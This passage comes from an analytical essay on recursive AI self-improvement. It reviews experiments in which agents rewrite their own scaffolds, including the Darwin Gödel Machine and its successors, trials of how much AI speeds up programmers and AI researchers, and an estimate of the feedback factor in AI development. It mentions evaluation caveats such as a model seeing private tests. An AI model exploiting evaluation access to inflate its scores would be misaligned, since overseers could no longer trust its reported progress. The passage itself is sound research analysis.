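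3. The model proposes a change to the scaffold, here a tool that replaces only a chosen passage, and the agent programs it.
4. The changed agent attempts benchmark tasks, and automatic tests score the results.
5. The system keeps or discards the change, usually on the strength of the score, and starts the next cycle from a version it has kept.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for complex software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their first agent ran on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing whole files.

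Every new version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. In each round, software picks a parent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.5 at first and 0.1 once it has four working offspring. One that solves 20% starts at about 0.05. The search therefore favours strong agents that it has not explored much, but it occasionally goes back to a weak one. OpenAI's o1 model reads the chosen parent's records and suggests one change, and the parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.

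Zhang and colleagues' first agent solved 20% of the tasks they used from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. In that run, OpenAI's o3-mini did the exercises and Claude made the changes to the agent's software. The improved agents could view selected lines, replace single passages, and attempt a task several times before choosing an answer.

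Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts missing. The Polyglot figures here are for a sample of 50 exercises:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, unchanged | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, latest version is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

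When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so most of the 30-point gain did not require the agent making the changes to improve. The other 11 points are some of the best evidence from any of these experiments that improvements lead to further improvements. The similar gap on Polyglot is probably not due to luck, since three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. But removing the archive lowered the SWE-bench score by 27 points, more than twice as much as removing self-improvement did. People wrote the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system can't edit either.

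The changes carried over well to some new settings and barely to others. With the scaffold from the SWE-bench run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench. The same scaffold roughly doubled the Polyglot score, from 14.2% to 28.9%, although the run had not included Polyglot. The scaffold from the Polyglot run helped other models much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Polyglot score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Both models had scored far higher than o3-mini with the original tools, so the changes from that run may mostly have worked around o3-mini's own difficulties.

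In the SWE-bench run, o1 also saw the private tests that decide whether a fault counts as fixed. It was asked for improvements that would help with any project, so the tests did not simply give away the answers. But someone who wants a better agent for her own work usually has no such tests to show the model. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

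### Better parents and better evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score as a sign that an agent will produce good successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from the Saudi university KAUST, drops this assumption, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants and a top scorer can have none. It instead pools the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants. According to the summary in Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this measure had a correlation of 0.778 with how well an agent's descendants went on to do, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's ranking.

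Good's argument depends on each machine being better than the last at designing its successor. A correlation of 0.285 suggests that task performance is a poor guide to that ability. The new measure mainly saved time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more of 60 SWE-bench tasks than its predecessor (56.7% against 53.3%), but was 2.4 to 6.9 times as fast.

In both systems, each change starts from a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two ways of comparing attempts. An agent can compare its own results on several tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to work out what the other did differently and builds that into its own code.

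Liu and colleagues compared their system with the older Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same starting agent for both. Each system had 200 task attempts and 24 changes to its own code. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the older system rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and the new one to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much wider on Polyglot, where the older system rose from 50.8% to 77.9% and the new one to 93.2%. The Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight high-end graphics chips.

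The difference between single runs may be partly luck. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between branches, their system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither kind of comparison. Unless the remaining kind of comparison hurts performance by itself, scores must vary by several points between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments cost too much to repeat many times.

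Their results on new tasks are more encouraging than those of the earlier systems. The scaffold from the Polyglot run raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder faults in larger programs, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel scaffold lowered it to 13.3%. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised a different model's score, that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 45% to 75%. So some of the changes were useful working habits that did not depend on one model or one set of tasks, although all the tasks were programming tasks.

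Group-Evolving Agents, another 2026 system in Zhou's survey, also shares experience between branches. Its best agent combined eight of nine key improvements, drawn from 17 ancestors, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent combined five, drawn from nine ancestors. Burtsev's idea of linked loops suggests this kind of advantage, although here the sharing took place within one experiment.

Better models raised scores by more than any of these refinements did. Qwen3.6 solved 68.3% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks before it changed its scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, with a model from 2024, ended its original run at 50% on a larger sample of SWE-bench tasks. Some of that difference may be because newer models saw these public tasks in training, a risk that Liu and colleagues mention.

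### Is a better agent a better improver?

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. They had one model solve tasks and another read the records and write the changes, mostly "skills", written procedures that the agent can load when it needs them. They compared seven models as improvers on three benchmarks. On each benchmark, the gains from the best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote changes that raised the score by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

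In one task, the agent repeatedly failed to filter a stream of data for events marked as finished. Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus each wrote a skill to correct this, and the two skills listed the same steps in the same order. The agent could solve the task with either one. Once a failure has been recorded, writing down how to avoid it may be fairly easy, so a more capable improver may add little.

If this held for every kind of change, the feedback factor k would be close to zero, since each round would make the agent better at its tasks but no better at making the next change. The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that programming new tools is different from writing advice. In its full version, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes. Self-improvement may have helped partly because fewer attempts broke the agent. That benefit is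 limited, because raising the share from 51.3% to 100% would less than double the number of working agents.

A system could also improve the improver deliberately. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the part that turns a failure into an instruction for the agent. Hyperagents, a 2026 system whose developers include several of the same researchers, merges the agent and its improver into one program that can edit all of itself, including how it makes new agents. *SIA* lists Hyperagents among the systems that do not change the model's weights, so a frozen model still limits what it can do.

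### One frozen model at three levels

Zhou's own system, Hierarchical Self-Improvement, shows how much a system gains when its improvement procedure can also be edited. It uses one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at three levels. The lowest level plays text-based games through a scaffold, and the middle level rewrites that scaffold. The top level rewrites the procedure that the middle level follows, including how to choose a version to start from and which versions to keep. No level can edit the code that runs the top level.

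Each run had five rounds. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning while it played and switched it on while it rewrote code, so that better play could not come from thinking longer during the game. The scores are percentages of the progress possible in each game:

| Game | First scaffold | Scaffold rewritten | Procedure rewritten too | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid of rooms) | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 39.3 |
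| Crafter (gathering resources to survive) | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| MiniHack (short dungeon tasks) | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| NetHack (a full dungeon game) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Rewriting the procedure added 4 to 19 points in four of the games. In Crafter, the most useful scaffold changes showed the model information that the game left implicit, such as what it was carrying and what it could make. The top level turned this into general advice for later rounds, such as preferring organized descriptions of the game over raw ones.

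However, improving the improver did not make the gains grow from round to round. The first round usually produced the largest gain. In Crafter, the fourth round produced the best version, and the fifth round's changes made it worse. A loop with k below 1 would behave this way, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later acceleration.

Zhou used three groups of puzzles from the game BabaIsAI to test whether the changes worked on unseen tasks, holding back a fifth of each group. In two groups, scores on the unseen puzzles rose from 3% to 98% and from 18% to 100%. In the third, which requires several steps in the right order, the score rose from 0% to 36%. By then the scaffold was using an ordinary search algorithm to find routes, so the model only had to choose where to go. Rewriting the procedure made little difference on these puzzles, and in one group the version that left the procedure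 unchanged scored slightly higher.

Some of the gain may come from the model doing its reasoning earlier. A model that can't reason at length during a game can still use a plan it worked out while rewriting the scaffold. Zhou did not run the first scaffold with reasoning switched on during play, so the results don't show how much of the gain would remain for a model that can reason both while rewriting and during play.

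To get started, the loop needs a score that can distinguish better versions from worse ones. On NetHack, the model made no measurable progress with the first scaffold, so nearly every version scored zero and the system could not tell which were better. A person might have noticed that one version survived a little longer and built on it, but the score did not register such differences. The game is hard for stronger models too, and the best score Zhou lists for any of them is 6.8%.

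Weak models can also fail to use good changes. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B loaded a saved skill in only about 25% of its attempts, while the strongest models did so in about 96%. When Qwen3-32B did load a skill, it often stopped following it partway through the task. Qwen3-235B, a mid-strength model, gained the most on SWE-bench, at 19.3 points. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6, probably because it could already solve most of the tasks that a better scaffold would have helped with.

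A scaffold can hinder a strong model. According to Zhou's survey, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 rewrote its own code over 15 rounds and raised its score from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks. On difficult mathematics and science questions, its score stayed near 76%, while the same kind of model scored 87% without a scaffold. Those questions need a long chain of reasoning, which the scaffold may have interrupted.

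### Why the gains shrink

Gains also shrink when an agent revises only its answers, not its software. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested two models on 55 software faults with three kinds of feedback, running each combination five times, for 1,650 runs in total. After the first round, the agent saw nothing from its previous attempt, only its previous repair, or both the repair and the tests that still failed. Claude Haiku's average gains in the three later rounds were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet's gains fell in much the same way.

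The type of feedback made no detectable difference, though with 55 tasks the experiment could easily have missed one. The choice of model made a large difference. Sonnet got at least 60% of the tests to pass on 85–89% of the tasks, and Haiku did so on 44–49%. At most 2.9% of later rounds made the code worse, but many changed nothing.

The shrinking gains are consistent with a fixed set of reachable changes, but the data can't show that this is the cause. The number of Sonnet's runs that could still improve fell from 113 to 49 out of 275 over the rounds, and the remaining tasks were harder. The loop also stopped as soon as a task passed, so the effect of further rounds on that task is unknown. The four-scaffold experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose would avoid both problems by running every round on every task. In the experiment they ran, no agent rewrote its scaffold.

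The 401 sessions of real programming have a similar problem. They contain 1,211 saved changes, and within a session each change tended to be about 77% as large as the one before. For programmers who worked before AI tools existed, the figure was 86%, so the decline isn't specific to AI. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also tested a prediction more specific to their theory, that if a more capable model can reach more changes, more of what it writes should survive the session. They found no difference between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, but developers often gave the two models different work, which could have hidden a difference.

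*SIA* comes closer to testing whether frozen weights set the limit, because it also updates the model's weights. In one of its three tasks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to match each description of a Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges. Changes to the scaffold raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, where progress stalled. The system then trained the model, using rewards for correct answers to adjust a small set of added weights, and accuracy rose to 70.1%. Weight updates also added to the scaffold's gains on the other two tasks, which were speeding up code for graphics chips and removing noise from gene activity data.

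The scaffold's part of the gain came mostly from building and tuning a standard statistical classifier that sorts texts by the fragments of words they contain, and had little to do with understanding law. This is useful engineering, but an agent can only do it once per task. Training then made the model better at writing such classifiers.

Two facts call for caution about the 70.1%. During training, the model's programs ran on the same 913 cases that produced the final score, so the model may have partly adapted to them. Also, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate model that the loop never changed, chose what to improve and rewrote the scaffold. *SIA* shows that training can keep improving an agent after scaffold changes stop helping, but not that the system making the improvements gets better at making them.

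### Would trying again have worked as well?

The best agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine attempt a task several times and choose one answer. Anyone could do something similar by running the original agent several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches with the same budget of five rounds. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, first when the agent had to judge its own work and then when it had the benchmark's tests:

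| Method | Own judgement | With tests, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold, rewritten for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold rewritten separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Neither way of rewriting the scaffold beat the best simple method. With tests available, five separate attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The shared rewritten scaffold solved 79.0% by the same measure, and 69.7% with a single attempt.

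The owner of a rewritten scaffold should be able to pay for it once and use it on every later task, whereas making five attempts at each task costs five times as much every time. Wang and colleagues checked whether the improvements carry over to new tasks by developing scaffolds on 45 tasks, choosing among them on 10 others and testing the chosen one on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the changes, which had helped only with the tasks used to develop them.

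This is strong evidence against one method on one benchmark. It doesn't overturn the results of Liu and colleagues, whose scaffolds helped on new benchmarks after 24 changes chosen from a branching archive. But Liu and colleagues compared their system with another self-improving one, and neither they nor Zhou compared theirs with using the same effort to make more attempts. Some of the gains they report might shrink in such a comparison.

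Wang and colleagues also found a case in which rewriting clearly helps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent had 2,000 moves and could change its scaffold at any time during a game. On 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its whole scaffold and 43.3 when it could not. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agents built tools for comparing successive screens and marking routes, which raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game from 11.8 to a perfect 100. In a second set of games, with 12 hours for each, the gains were smaller, at 13.3% for Opus and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

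Unlike Terminal-Bench, these games were unfamiliar to the agents, which started with low scores and got information from almost every move. On Terminal-Bench, a simple scaffold is already enough for most of the tasks the model can solve. The biologist's agent would therefore gain most from rewriting its scaffold when it takes on unfamiliar work that gives quick feedback. But each improvement in ARC-AGI-3 was made for one game, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a tool from one game helped in the next.

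A better model can also make such tools unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 on these games with a scaffold that could rewrite only its memory. The scaffold's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.0, though perhaps not under the same limit on moves.

### An outside test, a fixed set of tasks and a short run

Nearly all of these experiments rely on a test that the agent did not write and can't change. Without such a test, rewriting can make an agent worse. When GPT-5.4 had to judge its own work on Terminal-Bench, the shared scaffold it developed lowered its score from 75.3% to 69.7%. An agent that improved without limit would have to keep finding new things to get better at, and each would need its own test. In these experiments, people had already chosen the tasks and supplied the tests. The biologist has no such test for whether her notes are well filed,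 so she would have to judge the changes herself, and the agent could improve only as fast as she did so.

The tasks also stay the same in every round. This can make growth look larger than it is, for example when a scaffold helps only with the tasks it was developed on. It can also hide growth, because an agent that solves 93% of the Polyglot exercises can gain at most 7 more percentage points, and any new skills the benchmark doesn't test won't raise its score. A curve that flattens near the top of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agent has stopped improving.

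The runs are short, with five rounds in Zhou's system, 24 changes in Liu and colleagues' system and 80 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Many also start from deliberately simple scaffolds. An agent that can only replace whole files can be improved in many easy ways, most of which human engineers found long ago. Fast early progress may be little more than catching up with those engineers, and a short run can't show what happens after that.

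A longer run would help, but total scores would still not measure the feedback factor. Researchers could measure it by giving the improvers from rounds 0, 20, 40 and 80 the same unimproved agent and the same budget. If later improvers raised the agent's score by more, and the differences between them kept widening, gains would be feeding into further gains at an increasing rate. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test when they let the first agent make all the changes and found a gap of 11 points. That gap is one number from the end of a run, so it can't show whether the improver's advantage was still growing or had levelled off.

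## How much AI assistance speeds up the people who build AI

In the experiments on self-rewriting agents, software scored the changes with little human involvement. A personal augmentation system relies on its user to improve it, so its gains can compound only if better tools make her faster at improving the tools. Because most people who use AI at work do nothing that improves AI, this effect is easiest to measure among programmers and AI researchers.

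### Trials with experienced programmers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) later reported a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

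The developers didn't notice. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown result is out of date, because later models have long overtaken the tools it describes. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, could believe that the early models had been a hindrance but found it much harder to believe of the models available when the results came out. The participants' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with every later figure that rests on people's impressions of their own speed.

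METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time on average with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Some posts online presented the 18% as a proven boost, but Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR did not conclude this.

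METR thinks the new figures are unreliable and probably too low, mainly because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some wouldn't take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of their tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

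Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide a real effect. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven. If she keeps those three out of the trial, it will show no effect, although AI saves 15% of her time overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

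Agents also made the speedup harder to measure, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the agent's task took her. This affects people who run several agents at once, who might gain the most. METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks or assigning each person to work either always or never with AI.

In May 2026, METR published a survey with separate questions about speed and the value of the work, which can differ a lot. If an agent takes ten minutes to make a chart that would have taken the biologist a working day, it has done the job about fifty times as fast. But if she would never have spent a day on it, she has gained much less than a day's work.

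### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

AI companies have far more data than METR's trials produced, but no comparison group. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays, each defined as eight hours of an agent's running time, for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

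*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's update of November 2026, has better evidence about what the agents achieve. In October, working without help, they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader kinds of work, including 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

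Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may have come from researchers changing what they delegate. If researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, the gain is real, but less of it is due to the models.

When an agent succeeds 46% of the time, the time it saves depends on how long its results take to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. If checking takes half an hour, she spends 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours per task on average, and gets through 1.4 times as many tasks as before. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, and she'd have been quicker without the agent. She breaks even when checking takes about 83 minutes. This may partly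 explain why agents do so well at monitoring, where a false alarm often takes only a moment to recognize, and why people can lose time using a tool that works fairly often.

Ramez Naam, who puts more weight on reliability, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after a generous allowance for vague or impossible requests. For Google's agents, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are tens of times longer. This gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as workplace results, but 80% is an arbitrary threshold, because an agent that fails half the time is still useful when its mistakes are easy to spot.

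Researchers also still choose what to work on. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. The researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, one researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on the later stages of training still credited every idea to people.

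So far, AI assistance has only modestly sped up improvement in OpenAI's models. On the company's own capability index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that leading models in general have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. That would make OpenAI's progress 17% faster, though the comparison is rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks. In October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which shows how useful staff find the agents but is little evidence of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

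### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) adds that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

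Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and used to spend 12 of them writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading other people's code, attending meetings, and waiting for tests. If an agent now writes 80% of her code, it saves her at most 9.6 hours, so she can do about a third more work. If she spends five extra hours reading what the agent wrote, the gain falls to 13%. The share of code that machines write is therefore a poor measure of how much faster programmers work. By that measure, compilers, which have written practically all machine code for decades, would have made programmers infinitely fast.

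The number of lines of code is no better a measure. An agent can write long-winded code, and it makes small jobs so easy that engineers take on ones they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but no one would have assigned a person to it for that long. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

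In March 2026, METR found that the maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code has since become about as good as their own. Even so, human review has become a bottleneck at the company because it now produces code faster than people can review it. Part of the solution is to have Claude review code too. When Anthropic tried this on old changes, Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

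An engineer's judgement is harder to hand over to AI. Favaro and Clark had models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had led a working session in an unhelpful direction. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Such a tool could prevent some wasted work, but a researcher who always followed it would often do worse.

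### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing there is to an outside audit of the feedback loop at a leading AI company. METR tried to measure the output of AI research, meaning how fast the models themselves get better, rather than inputs such as hours and lines of code. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data that included test scores for unreleased models.

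METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The rate of improvement on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. People still directed the research and mostly used the models as assistants.

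The estimated doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI research may be advancing fastest. According to Naam, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR had the advantage of seeing Anthropic's internal data on computing, but spending also pays for staff and experiments, so METR and the economists may both be partly right.

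Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

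Still, the estimate implied more feedback than expected. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

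### Narrow programs that save computing power

All these figures are for general models that help with many parts of research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is closer to a narrow agent. It improves programs that a computer can score. Google's Gemini models propose changes and automatic tests evaluate them, in much the same cycle that the self-rewriting agents use.

Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve had also made one piece of the code that trains Gemini run 23% faster. That piece took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so training became 1% shorter. Genewein and colleagues also mention improvements to chip circuits.

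Gemini models drive AlphaEvolve, so a program helped produce its own successor. Savings of 1% and 0.7% are worth a great deal of money to a company of Google's size, but they are tiny as feedback. Together they act like an increase of about 1.7% in computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, 1.7% equals less than three days of ordinary progress. A Gemini model that takes 1% less time to train also isn't noticeably better at finding the next saving.

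The gains look much larger outside production, as in a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But Favaro and Clark point out that the possible speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have already spent years removing inefficiencies from the code that trains leading models.

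Agents have also done well on one piece of open-ended research. Anthropic had them study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. If results like this did carry over, narrow agents could contribute much more than the few days that AlphaEvolve did.

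### What people report about their own work

People at AI companies report very large effects in surveys, although METR's developers showed how wrong such answers can be. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, users of its strongest internal model put their own gain at about 12 times in informal polls. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the company's speed. Over the same period, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, so even if the employees' estimates were right, most of their gain did not translate into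 faster model improvement.

Some of it may go into ideas that nobody has time to follow up. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Similarly, the biologist's agent can suggest twenty genes worth studying in a morning, but each still needs weeks of laboratory work.

### An estimate of the feedback factor

These measurements allow a rough estimate of the feedback factor, k. Each round lasts one year, and one unit is a year's progress at the pace before AI began to help. The factor k is the extra progress that one unit produces in the following year.

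For an AI company, the estimate multiplies how much more work people do with the better tools by the share of that extra work that goes into AI research, the share of the company's progress that comes from its own research, and the share of the benefit that remains when computing power is limited.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved in a 40-hour week | 7 | 30 |
| Extra work this makes possible | 21% | 300% |
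| Share of the extra work that goes into research on AI | 50% | 90% |
| Share of progress from the company's own research | 23% | 58% |
| Share left after limits on computing power | 30% | 70% |
| **k (product of the last four rows)** | **0.007** | **1.1** |

The seven hours come from METR's second trial, in which AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%. Someone who finishes 40 hours' work in 33 has time for 21% more. The 30 hours come from the Anthropic poll, since a person who produces four times as much does 40 hours' work in 10. Both cases overstate the effect of last year's improvement in the tools, because older tools already saved some of that time.

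The estimate of how much progress comes from the company's own research uses three growth rates from Genewein and colleagues. Each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Because these factors multiply, each one's share of progress is its share of the sum of their logarithms, which is 45% for algorithms. More research labour mainly speeds up algorithmic progress. The low case assumes that the company makes half of the algorithmic progress it uses and gets the rest from published work and rivals. The high case uses a faster estimate for algorithms, 6-fold a year, and assumes that the company makes all of that progress itself.

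The other two rows are guesses. The range for computing power has to be wide because the two attempts to measure whether research labour can replace it reached opposite results. The estimate also counts a gain only in the year after it appears. A tool that stays useful for longer would raise k, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would lower it.

A gain almost disappears after one round in the low case, while the loop just about sustains itself in the high case if the staff are right that they produce four times as much. If they produce only twice as much and every other assumption stays at its high value, k falls to 0.37.

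METR's audit allows a simpler estimate of k, because it compares finished models and so already includes the effects of outside ideas and limited computing. If Anthropic made one unit of progress in the year to October 2025 and two in the next, and AI accounts for 80% of the difference, k was about 0.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, which gives a range for k of 0.24 to 1.6. The speed-up of 1.4 for all developers gives a k of 0.32. Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method, since a 9% gain in productivity per index point is 0.6 of the 15% they thought necessary. For a leading AI company in late 2026, k is probably below 1, but the margin is too uncertain to rely on. If k is 0.8, feedback would multiply an initial gain by five before levelling off.

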